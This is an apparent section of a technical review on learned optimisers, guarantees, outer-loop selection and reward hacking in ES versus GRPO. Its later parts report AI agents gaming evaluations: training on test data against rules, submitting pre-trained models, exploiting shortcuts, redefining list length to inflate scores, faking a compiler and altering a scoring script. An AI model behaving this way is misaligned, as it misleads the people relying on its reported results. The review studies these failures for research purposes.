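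STAR remained stable for nearly 100 times as many steps as in its outer training. After outer training on a single small clothing classifier, it trained a transformer with 175 times as many parameters for five times as many steps. The original optimiser diverged on all four unfamiliar tasks in the paper's main comparison. With the right weight decay, STAR performed about as well as a tuned Adam, but the right value differed between tasks.

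The eigenvalue condition inspired STAR but does not prove that STAR is stable. The theorem assumes that P and H are constant, but STAR's output depends on the gradients, and a network's curvature changes as it trains. This gap is serious because, as Harrison and colleagues note, neural network training tends to run into the upper limit. They also say it is unclear how far such training resembles a convex problem.

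Martin and Furieri (2024), in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory*, prove convergence for non-convex losses. Their rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ + vₜ

where vₜ is the output of a learned network. If the loss is smooth and bounded below, η is less than 1/L and the sum of ‖vₜ‖² over all steps is finite, the gradient goes to zero. The proof adds up the changes in the loss as before, with an extra term proportional to ‖vₜ‖² for the damage the learned part can do. A learned term that shrinks like 1/t qualifies and can still carry the model any distance, because the sum of 1/t is infinite. One that shrinks like 1/√t does not qualify.

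They also prove the converse, that any rule whose updates and gradients both have finite sums of squares can be written in this form, so the restriction excludes no algorithm that converges in this sense. A second version works with batches taken in a fixed order, provided the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace.

In a test on a one-layer digit classifier, this second version reached 87.0% accuracy after 20 steps, compared with 79.7% for the best hand-written rule. An unrestricted LSTM optimiser reached 82.2%. Its accuracy later stayed close to the restricted rule's, but its updates never shrank to zero and the classifier's parameters kept growing.

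The theorem has two main weaknesses when applied to a large model. The first is that it assumes the loss is smooth, with curvature no greater than some constant L. Even the simple loss ½(ab − 1)², which multiplies two weights as successive layers of a network do, has curvature b² along a. No finite L covers every value of b, so no fixed learning rate meets the theorem's condition everywhere. An engineer could assume that the weights stay within some range, but the learned term might move them outside it.

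The second weakness is that the guarantee applies only as the number of training steps goes to infinity. The learned term could push the model in harmful directions for the first million steps and then switch off, and the sum of its squares would still be finite. Since language model training stops after a planned number of steps, the theorem places no useful bound on the loss of the finished model. Martin and Furieri acknowledge that their method shifts the difficulty to choosing a metric that reflects what the designers want, such as the right balance between speed and solution quality.

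The more recent *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees* (Martin, Manchester and Furieri, 2025) also guarantees a rate of convergence. It starts with a hand-written rule that multiplies the distance to the solutions by at most γ < 1 at every step. It shows that a learned term can be added without changing γ if the term shrinks like γᵗ times a power of t. The distance to the solutions then shrinks in the same way, however badly the outer loop chose the meta-parameters.

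This covers gradient descent on some non-convex losses, but only if the negative gradient always has a component towards the nearest solution that is proportional to the distance. This condition rules out saddle points and poor local minima, so it excludes even the two-valley example. The guaranteed rate can also be very slow. If that component is μ times the distance, gradient descent with η = μ/L² has γ = √(1 − μ²/L²). For L/μ = 100, reducing the distance tenfold could take 46,000 steps.

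### Bounds over a distribution of tasks

The guarantees so far cover every problem in a class, including very unusual ones. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead bounds the average score on new tasks from the same distribution as the practice tasks. In *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms*, Sucker and Ochs (2022) applied this theory to learned optimisation and tested the approach by learning the hyperparameters of standard algorithms.

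The outer loop learns a probability distribution Q over meta-parameters instead of a single setting. Before it sees any tasks, the designers choose a starting distribution P. Suppose scores lie between 0 and C, with lower scores better, and the outer loop trains on n independent tasks. A standard bound, which Martin and colleagues also use, then has the form

R ≤ r + sC²/(8n) + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/s

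Here r is the average score on the practice tasks and R is the expected score on new ones. KL(Q‖P) measures how far the outer loop has moved from the starting distribution, and s is a positive constant fixed in advance. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

With the best s, the gap between R and r is at most C√(K/2n), where K = KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ). For C = 1, δ = 0.05 and a KL of 10, this bound is about 0.08 with 1,000 tasks. A flexible neural rule might have a KL of 1,000, which raises the bound to 0.71. Reducing it to 0.08 again would require about 78,000 tasks.

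The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of practice tasks, because an unlucky sample could make the optimiser look better than it is. It is not the chance that the next training run will succeed. Even when the bound holds, it limits only the average score. An average of 0.1 could mean that every run scores 0.1, or that one in ten fails completely and the rest are perfect.

Sucker and Ochs treat the chance that a run converges as a separate quantity, which designers can trade against speed. They prove that their learned algorithms outperform related worst-case algorithms, even when designers require convergence on every problem. This is possible because a worst-case design must handle problems that the task distribution may rarely or never produce. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (2024) extends the approach and reports faster learned algorithms in four experiments, ranging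 from smooth, strongly convex problems to non-smooth, non-convex ones.

PAC-Bayes bounds work without convexity but assume a fixed task distribution, which is hard to reconcile with large-model training. Engineers want an optimiser for next year's architectures and data, which nobody can sample today. Sampling even current tasks would take hundreds of full-size training runs. Small practice tasks need less compute, but a bound based on them applies only to other small tasks of the same kind. If Celo2's four practice tasks were a random sample of everything engineers might train, the bound with a KL of 10 would allow a gap of 1.3, which is useless because scores range only from 0 to 1.

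### Tuning one step size

The outer loop also has to find good meta-parameters, and this is easiest to analyse when there is only one. *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach* (2020) studies an outer loop that tunes the learning rate η of gradient descent on quadratic losses. If the loss has curvatures hᵢ and the run starts at distances xᵢ from the minimum, the final loss after T steps is

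½ Σᵢ hᵢ xᵢ² (1 − ηhᵢ)^(2T)

Each term is an even power of a linear function of η, so their sum, the outer objective, is convex in η. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum, and the sign of the derivative always shows which direction leads to it.

The size of the derivative is still a problem. In the earlier one-parameter example, it differed by 75 orders of magnitude between ηh = 0.5 and ηh = 2.2. Scoring the logarithm of the final loss, divided by T, changes the derivative to −2h/(1 − ηh), which is −4h in the first case and about 1.7h in the second, so one outer step size can work for both. The best η is the same because taking a logarithm does not change which loss is lowest. Ordinary backpropagation may still fail because intermediate numbers can be too small or too large for the computer to represent.

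Finding the best η for the training loss does not guarantee a good model, even on a quadratic. Suppose the true value of a parameter is 1, but noise in the training data moves the minimum of the training loss to 1 + e, where e has mean zero and variance v. Gradient descent from zero covers a fraction s of the distance to that minimum. The training loss is lowest at s = 1, whereas the expected squared error of the parameter, which determines the loss on new data, is

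(1 − s)² + s²v

This is lowest at s = 1/(1 + v). With v = 1, the best choice is to go halfway, for an error of 0.5. Going all the way gives an error of 1, no better than not training at all. If the curvature is 1 and the run has 100 steps, going halfway requires η ≈ 0.007, but training loss is lowest at η = 1. An outer loop that perfectly minimised training loss would therefore choose a learning rate about 144 times too high.

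The 2020 paper contains a similar result for many parameters and noisy data. With high probability, some learning rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, makes the main part of the error clearly lower than much smaller or larger rates do. A longer run therefore needs a smaller learning rate, which has the same effect as stopping early.

Held-out data matter most when the training set is small or noisy. More examples reduce v, and when v is small the two meta-objectives lead to almost the same result. At v = 0.01, the best error is 0.0099, compared with 0.0100 for fitting the training data completely. Harrison and colleagues used training loss to remove one source of variation from their experiments, so their results on stability do not address overfitting.

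In language model pretraining, the training loss is close to the loss on unseen text if the run uses each piece of text only once, because each batch is still new to the model when its loss is measured. The two losses can differ more in fine-tuning, where a model may train on the same few thousand examples several times.

Held-out data can correct for noise in the training examples, but not for a mistake in the loss itself. For example, Krueger and colleagues describe a recommendation system that could predict clicks accurately on held-out data because it had made its users more predictable.

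## Can an outer loop raise its score in ways its designers did not intend?

An outer loop can raise its score in unintended ways, even if the scoring method stays the same. In small experiments by Krueger and colleagues, learners that behaved as intended often stopped doing so once the researchers added an outer loop. In many newer outer loops, a language model proposes the changes, and people who run them often find that a high-scoring result exploits the scoring program or the test data. How often this happens varies widely between tasks, and one search produced research agents that did it less than the agent it started from.

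### Incentives that a learner does not act on

The recommendation system mentioned earlier can raise its score by making its users more predictable, which changes the data it later receives. Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. Such a shift can also be desirable, as when a driver brakes in response to a collision warning and avoids the predicted crash.

They distinguish three conditions. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would take up the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner does take up the behaviour more often than chance. For example, a recommender may have an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict. If its training rule only compares each prediction with the next click, training doesn't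 link today's recommendation to next month's users, so the incentive stays hidden.

Designers may depend on an incentive staying hidden without knowing that it exists. Krueger and colleagues tested whether an outer loop could reveal one, mostly using population-based training (PBT). PBT pauses its learners after every T inner steps, a period called the interval, and does the following:

1. It scores every learner.
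2. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both their parameters and their hyperparameters.
3. It randomly perturbs the hyperparameters of all the learners but leaves their parameters alone.

If one learner happens to find a behaviour that raises its score, the next copying step can spread it directly to other learners, and a single training run has many such steps.

### A game against one's own past

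The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns ½ more than cooperating on the current step, whatever the agent did before. It also lowers the next step's reward by 1, because the agent then starts from the upper row. An agent that always defects therefore gets −½ per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0.

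The designers want a learner that counts only its present reward, since such a learner has no incentive to influence its own future data. The learner should therefore defect, and cooperation counts as failure. Each agent is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes rewarded actions more likely, and it gives future rewards zero weight.

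Without an outer loop, agents almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training (PBT) to tune the learning rate, scoring each agent by its reward on the last step of the interval. With large populations, many agents cooperated, even though the reward table had not changed.

A short calculation shows how the two loops can pull in opposite directions. If an agent cooperates with probability p on every step, its average reward is

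p − p/2 − ½ = p/2 − ½

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated on the previous step, and the second is the cost of cooperating now. The inner loop treats the previous step as fixed, so it responds only to the cost and lowers p. The outer loop compares whole agents, and those with a higher p score better on average. The outer loop can therefore select for a higher p without an agent that plans ahead, let alone a mesa-optimiser, since p is a single number and cannot represent a plan.

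Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to include a few unusually cooperative agents for PBT to copy. It was also more common with shorter intervals, because PBT then selects more often and the inner loop has less time to push agents back towards defection.

### Longer horizons and correlated actions

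One possible explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer time scale. To test this, the researchers replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE learner, which copied nothing and instead adjusted the agents' parameters to increase their total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than one, as expected if the outer loop favours cooperation only when it counts the next step's reward.

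But PBT produced some cooperation even when T was one. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also exploits a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and so starts from the better row. They tested this with Q-learning and no outer loop. Their Q-learner averages the rewards it has received for each action and takes the action with the higher average, except on one step in ten, when it chooses at random.

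Let a be the share of defections that follow a defection, and b the share of cooperative moves that follow a cooperative one. The averages are then

defect: ½ − a

cooperate: b − 1

If each action follows itself half the time, defecting looks better, with an average reward of 0 against −½ for cooperating. If each action follows itself three-quarters of the time, both average −¼, and with any more repetition cooperating looks better. The learner gives no weight to future rewards, but its tendency to repeat actions distorts its estimate of the present reward.

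Ten of 30 Q-learners ended up cooperating most of the time, and this persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. However, the researchers had to start the Q-learners with a previous move of cooperation and one invented memory of a defection that had earned −½. Without this setup, the Q-learners always defected. The experiment shows that the correlation can be enough to produce cooperation, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

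In the paper's small example of PBT at T = 1, five agents cooperate and earn 0 until one defects and earns ½. PBT copies the defector over another agent. The copy also earns ½ on its first defection, while the original defector now earns −½. If we follow the same rules for a few more steps, both defectors fall to −½, below the cooperators, and PBT replaces them one after the other, so defection never spreads beyond two agents. This explains how cooperation can survive but not how it starts, because a lone cooperator among defectors would earn −1 and PBT would replace it immediately.

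### Prediction and recommendation

Supervised learning can have the same problem. In a second test, the learner receives no inputs and has to predict two numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first number is exactly zero if the learner's previous prediction for the second was above 0.5, and otherwise has a variance of σ².

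Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes σ² from the error on the next step. This lowers the long-run error if σ² is greater than 0.25. Gradient descent alone passed this test, but adding population-based training (PBT) with a large population often led to predictions that were less accurate now but made the later task easier.

The researchers also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interests them, and seeing an article always increases their interest in its topic. The recommender is a small network trained to predict clicks. Every 10 steps, PBT compared 20 learners and copied the most accurate ones. The researchers ran 20 trials with and without PBT, using matching random seeds.

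With PBT, accuracy rose faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated the service.

Faster learning does not fully explain the extra shift. When Krueger and colleagues compared learners with the same accuracy, PBT was associated with larger shifts above 60% accuracy and smaller ones below it. They suggest that only relatively strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. This is hard to confirm, because users who have already become predictable can also raise a learner's accuracy.

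### Moving learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which runs N copies of the environment for N learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step, in a fixed rotation. If N is larger than the interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the outer loop next acts. In the game, a learner that cooperates still loses ½, but the benefit of 1 now goes to the next learner in that copy, which is a competitor, so PBT stops selecting for cooperation.

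Context swapping brought unwanted behaviour close to its original level in both simple tests. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped the Q-learners from settling on cooperation.

Swapping recommenders between copies of the service did not work in the news simulation. With population-based training (PBT), users changed about as fast and as much as they did without swapping, and without PBT the swapping mainly made learning harder. The copies develop different audiences over time, so a recommender that suits one copy may be wrong for the next. A company with one real user base would have a more basic problem because it cannot create independent copies of its users.

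These are all toy environments that the researchers built to contain the incentive. The results show that an outer loop can change a learner's behaviour while the reward stays the same, but they don't show how often this happens in real systems.

The results of these experiments also apply only partly to learned optimisers. Both outer loops changed the learners' parameters directly, whereas the outer loop of a learned optimiser can influence them only through the update rule. Most practice tasks also use fixed datasets, which a model's predictions cannot alter, so there is no incentive to change the data. Such an incentive could arise if the practice tasks involved reinforcement learning or live users.

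### When a language model writes the candidates

A model can also get a misleading score by exploiting the scoring program, without influencing its data. This becomes more likely when the outer loop searches over program text. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models repeatedly edit a program and an evaluation function scores each version. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program and the evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for more than 2,300 experiments over three months.

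The mathematicians often found that a promising score came from an exploit. In one case, a program defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. An evaluation function that uses the list's length to count the points in a construction could then return 600 when there are only 500. Protecting the function's code does not prevent this, because the function still has to process whatever the candidate program returns.

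Before each experiment, a language model checked the set-up for weaknesses, using a critique prompt that listed exploits the AlphaEvolve team had met during development. This check was good at catching common exploits, but new ones still commonly appeared during the search. Users typically ran a short experiment, inspected the results, changed the evaluation function and started again. Pictures of the constructions helped, because the programs could be more than 1,000 lines long.

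The study does not count the exploits or measure what share of them the critique prompt caught. It relies on interviews, messages and usage logs, and most of the researchers work for the company that built the system. They acknowledge limited evidence for how well their tools work.

Users sometimes have to score something other than their exact goal for the search to work. One mathematician wanted to cut every edge in a set with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) as possible. Scoring only complete solutions gave the search too little guidance, so the team discussed giving partial credit, with a high penalty for each missed edge. The mathematician pointed out that cutting 99% of the edges was a very different problem from cutting them all.

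### Automated machine-learning research

Language-model agents can also run machine-learning experiments. An agent edits the training code, runs it, reads the score and tries again, which makes it an outer loop around ordinary training runs. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents ten hours on one GPU to improve a small language model's score on a chosen benchmark. The rules banned training on the test data or submitting a different model.

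Some agents nevertheless trained on the test set, and others submitted a model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Both raise the score without improving the training method. The best agent averaged 23.2%, while the developers' own versions of the models averaged 51.1%, so an agent could raise its score substantially by downloading one. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check for violations and gave flagged runs the untrained model's score.

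In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) removed four of the PostTrainBench rules and ran the task five times. In four runs, the agent exploited the benchmark, and its model scored between 70.1% and 99.4% on a coding test. The model from the remaining run scored 4.3%.

Their own benchmark gives a better measure of how often this happens. It consists of three artificial prediction tasks, each with a shortcut that improves the public test score but fails on hidden data. In one task, each row of data comes from a source, such as a device, that has its own random offset. The training and public test sets share sources, so an agent can find a source's offset by averaging that source's training values. The hidden test uses new sources, whose offsets can't be found this way.

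| Task | Shortcut | Runs judged to exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared sources | Average the source's training values | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicate rows | Copy the value of the matching training row | 72.5% |
| Random labels | Fit the public test labels | 16.3% |

Across seven agents, the overall rate was 57.1%. In the first two tasks, which measure prediction error, runs judged to use a shortcut typically had an error about 1.0 higher on the hidden data than on the public test, compared with a typical difference of 0.01 for the other runs.

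It is debatable whether all of this is reward hacking. Half the prompts asked only for the best score and did not mention leakage, and looking up a device's training values is a reasonable method if the same devices will appear later. The other half warned against relying on shared sources and duplicates, but the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. Those runs are better evidence of a gap between the score and what the designers intended. Most of the agents also noted in their own records that they had recognised the shortcut or questioned the method.

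Such behaviour is not universal. Prasad and colleagues found no exploitation when five agents worked on pretraining a small language model with autoresearch, an open-source tool, even after the researchers added pressure and set impossible targets. They ran only a few such experiments, but suggest that strict experimental procedures helped, and that pretraining offers endless small but legitimate improvements to try. In an early trial, telling agents to log their experiments also seemed to help, but asking them to assess whether each logged experiment was valid made no difference in the main benchmark.

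The outer loop can also rewrite the research agent. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose 99 rewrites of an agent's code over eight days. The system tested each rewritten agent on programming and machine-learning tasks and scored the solutions on data the agent could not use. It accepted seven rewrites, which raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778.

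The researchers then gave the agents a new kind of task, making small GPU programs called kernels run faster. The agents could measure a kernel's speed only in isolation. After putting the kernels into real training runs, the researchers judged that the original agent had exploited the speed test in 55% of 38 cases, compared with 32% for the final agent. The outer loop had never selected for this reduction.

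The drop from 21 cases to 12 comes from a single run by researchers at a company that develops such agents, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The cause is also unknown. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that hidden data will determine its score, which may have contributed to the drop. Scoring on hidden data could also have favoured agents that relied less on shortcuts. Another rewrite repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever one test failed. The repair was useful, but it means the search could alter part of its own evaluation.

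### What widens the gap

A longer horizon lets the outer loop select for delayed effects. The REINFORCE experiment with T > 1 is direct evidence of this in a toy setting. Lengthening the horizon is also the usual remedy for short-horizon bias, so the same change can help an outer loop find both good learning rates and delayed benefits that the designers did not want. So far, the claim that this would happen in a full-size learned optimiser rests only on argument.

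Some evidence suggests that longer tasks leave more room for exploits. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The 90th-percentile gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised test inputs. But the gap does not measure exploitation alone, because it can also come from honest mistakes, such as features that work separately but fail together.

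The argument that more selection widens the gap between score and true quality is partly mathematical. Suppose the candidates' true quality and the errors in their scores both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 10 candidates scores about 2.2 points above average, and the best of 1,000 about 4.6. On average, half of that lead is error, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles the gap, but it also roughly doubles the gain in true quality.

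Rare exploits are more damaging. If one candidate in 1,000 has an exploit worth 10 points, a search of 10 candidates has a 1% chance of including one with the exploit, and a search of 1,000 has a 63% chance. That candidate would nearly always be selected, displacing a candidate without the exploit that is about 2.3 points better than average.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Larger populations and more frequent selection increased cooperation in the game, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, more search steps did not close the gap and sometimes widened it. But Srikanth and colleagues' kernel results improved after 85 rounds of selection. The choice of search method, such as ES or reinforcement learning, may also matter.

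The claim that a more capable proposer widens the gap is supported mostly by argument. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score compresses many human aims into one number, so good and bad behaviour can receive the same score. When the bad behaviour is easier to produce, a stronger optimiser is more likely to find it. The paper presents this as a hypothesis. The redefined list in AlphaEvolve fits this hypothesis, since random changes to a program would be very unlikely to produce such an exploit.

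But Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores for more capable models. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, and the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests. Prasad and colleagues, by contrast, found the highest rate of exploitation in Claude Opus 4.6 (76.1%) and the lowest in Kimi K2.5 (20.8%), but many of the Kimi runs logged no experiments. Among the Kimi runs that logged any, the rate was 46.8%.

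The two benchmarks may conflict because an honest program can pass every test in SpecBench, whereas the shortcut in the first two BAITBENCH tasks gives a better public score than any honest method can reach. Greater skill can therefore bring a model closer to what the designers want in SpecBench, but in those BAITBENCH tasks, being better at the intended task does not remove the advantage of using the shortcut.

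## Do evolution strategies exploit flawed rewards less than reinforcement learning does?

Evolution strategies (ES) may exploit flawed rewards less than reinforcement learning does, but the direct evidence comes from one small experiment. When researchers rewarded a language model for short answers, it still answered in words after training with ES, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, sometimes trained it to produce meaningless symbols. The researchers suggest that ES can only settle on a model if slightly altered copies of it also score well, but related experiments provide little support for this explanation. ES also changes a model's parameters much more than GRPO does, mostly at random, and this can damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

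### Rewarding short answers

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on just two questions, "Solve: 3 + 5 =" and one about whether penguins can fly. The shortest correct answers were "8" and "No". The reward was

R = −|length of the response − length of the shortest correct answer|

where length is the number of characters. The best possible reward is zero. The response "8" earns it on the first question, but so does "#", because the reward ignores whether the answer is right.

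Each run lasted 1,000 updates, with four runs per setting. At each update, GRPO sampled 30 responses per question and ES tested 30 perturbed copies of the model. The researchers ran ES without a KL penalty, and GRPO both without one and with ten penalty strengths, β, from 0.01 to 1. The penalty discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, which is how differently two models assign probabilities to text.

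They then tested the models on eight new questions, such as the capital of France. The table shows the settings with an average reward above 0.85, on a scale where the best responses score about 1. The averages leave out runs that exploited the reward.

| Method | Reward | KL from original | Meaningless output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.86 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 | in some runs |
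| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 | none |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 | none |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.27 | none |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.81 | none |

ES earned rewards as high as GRPO's, so it did not avoid the exploit just by learning less. It was also more consistent, with a standard deviation between runs of less than 0.01, compared with about 0.04 to 0.06 for GRPO. But a slightly stronger penalty stopped GRPO from producing nonsense, with almost no loss of reward, so the practical advantage of ES here is that engineers don't have to find that penalty.

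The KL figures are less reliable. GRPO stayed closest to the original model when trained without a penalty, even though a penalty should keep it closer, and its KL varied widely between runs.

The number of runs is also small. Qiu and colleagues ran ES four times at each of three noise scales, and none of these 12 runs produced nonsense. But if ES failed 22% of the time, about one in 20 sets of 12 runs would still have no failures. The 2026 version of their paper still claims "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking", but no other group seems to have repeated the experiment.

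A more basic limitation is that the exploit scored no higher than an honest answer, since "8" and "#" both receive the maximum reward. The experiment therefore tests whether training drifts into nonsense that scores equally well, not whether ES would resist an exploit that scores higher than every honest answer, like the shortcuts in two of the BAITBENCH tasks.

### Does averaging over copies rule out exploits?

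Qiu and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. First, ES improves the average score of many copies of a model, each with slightly altered weights. If a model exploits the reward, usually few of its altered copies score well. Second, GRPO chooses every token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so it has many chances to produce a symbol that earns reward, and training then makes that symbol more likely. In ES, each copy gives its most likely answer, so ES can reward a symbol only once it is some copy's first choice.

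The first reason assumes that exploits occupy narrow regions of parameter space, but a model can strongly favour one output without being sensitive to changes in its parameters. Suppose a model chooses between a word and a symbol, and outputs the symbol with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z depends on the parameters. At z = 10, the model almost always outputs the symbol. If a perturbation lowers z to 7, the probability is still 99.9%, so the perturbed copy earns nearly the same reward. An exploit that training has firmly established could therefore be very robust to noise, and averaging over copies would not remove it.

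ES favours flatter regions when other things are equal, but it can reach a model that scores much better than nearby models. In Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, the trained model scored several standard deviations above its perturbed copies.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tested whether favouring flat regions prevents reinforcement learning from exploiting flawed rewards. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics problems with a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the true score peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. With sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks flat regions, the score was still 0.44 after one pass but also reached zero after two. Penalising large gradients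 gave a similar result.

Restricting the direction of the updates did work. Deng and colleagues first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its weights moved. They then kept only the part of each reinforcement learning gradient that lay along those directions. The true score was still above 0.5 after two passes.

This preliminary study tested only one model and one loophole. It did not include ES, whose perturbations may smooth the reward over a much larger region. Still, it is evidence against the general idea that flatness is enough. If staying within trusted directions is what matters, ES has no obvious advantage, because it moves the model in nearly every direction.

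### Does reinforcement learning narrow a model's answers?

The evidence is better for the second reason, that reinforcement learning concentrates on a few outputs. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* compares how often models succeed on a single try and at least once in 32 tries. A model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from extra tries. The researchers used 32 copies for ES and eight responses per question for GRPO, to match the two methods' total computation.

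The first three models in the table were trained on school mathematics and tested on six benchmarks. The last was trained on harder mathematics and tested on four. Each cell gives the average percentage of problems solved in one try and in 32 tries.

| Model | Original | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
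| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO scored higher than ES on every model when given one try, but ES scored higher when given 32. On the first three models, GRPO's 32-try average fell below the original model's. With ES, the 32-try score rose above the original model's, though only by 0.1 points on the 7B model. Changing the model less than GRPO does can't alone explain this rise, because it would only keep the score at its original level. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also presents ES as a way to widen the range of problems a model can solve.

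Two of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where success within 32 tries depends mostly on how varied the answers are. On a question with four options, random guessing would succeed at least once in 32 tries 99.99% of the time. Without those two benchmarks, ES still leads GRPO by about 1 to 3 points on each of the first three models.

The paper's theoretical explanation starts from the variety among the copies. If one copy solves a problem 10% of the time and another 50%, one try from each has a 55% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 51% for two tries from a single model with the average rate of 30%. But the finished model is a single model, and the proof covers it only if its success rates almost exactly match those of a mixture of the copies. For a two-point advantage over 32 tries, the KL divergence between the two sets of success rates would have to be below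 about 0.0000008. The measured gains are therefore better evidence than the proof.

These results make it more plausible that GRPO could turn a lucky symbol into its standard answer. But none of the benchmarks was designed to include an exploit, so the results don't show that a wider range of answers protects against one.

### A random walk through parameter space

ES and GRPO can reach similar accuracy while changing the model in very different ways. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and yes-or-no reading questions, with 200 examples of each. They switched off GRPO's KL penalty to make the comparison cleaner. When they trained a separate model for each task, ES with 300 updates beat GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. ES with 100 updates beat GRPO on three tasks but was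 6.8 points behind on chemistry.

They then trained one model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 ES updates per task. With standardised scores, each ES step has a length of about α√(d/N), as explained earlier. If successive steps point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up, so after T steps the squared distance from the start is about

α²Td/N

Hoy and colleagues used a learning rate of α = 0.00075 and N = 30 copies on a model with about 4 billion parameters. The formula gives distances of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the model a distance of only 1.0 after the first task and 1.8 after all four.

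The close match is less surprising than it looks, because each step has a fixed length and new noise. The formula would fail only if the steps kept pointing the same way or the reward kept pulling the parameters back. The result shows that neither effect was large in most directions. The formula did not fit the parameters of the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the model, but these are a tiny share of the total.

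ES and GRPO changed the model's parameters in almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine of about 0.0001. Hoy and colleagues could still blend the two sets of parameters in different proportions without a sharp loss of accuracy. This fits the earlier explanation that small populations suffice because most directions in parameter space have little effect on the rewarded task.

### Damage to other abilities

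A direction in parameter space that has little effect on the rewarded task may still affect other abilities. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and one ability depends only on x while another depends only on y. The score for each ability falls by half the square of its parameter's distance from the best value. The ES reward depends only on the first ability. Each update adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both parameters, and the reward moves x 10% of the way back to its best value.

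The noise in x soon balances the pull, and the first ability's average loss settles at about 0.03. Nothing pulls y back, so the second ability's average loss reaches 0.5 after 100 updates and 2 after 400. An engineer who watched only the reward would miss this. GRPO would change y very little, because a parameter that doesn't affect the rewarded answers has a gradient of zero.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* reports this kind of damage in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The researchers trained the model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 updates, ES had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

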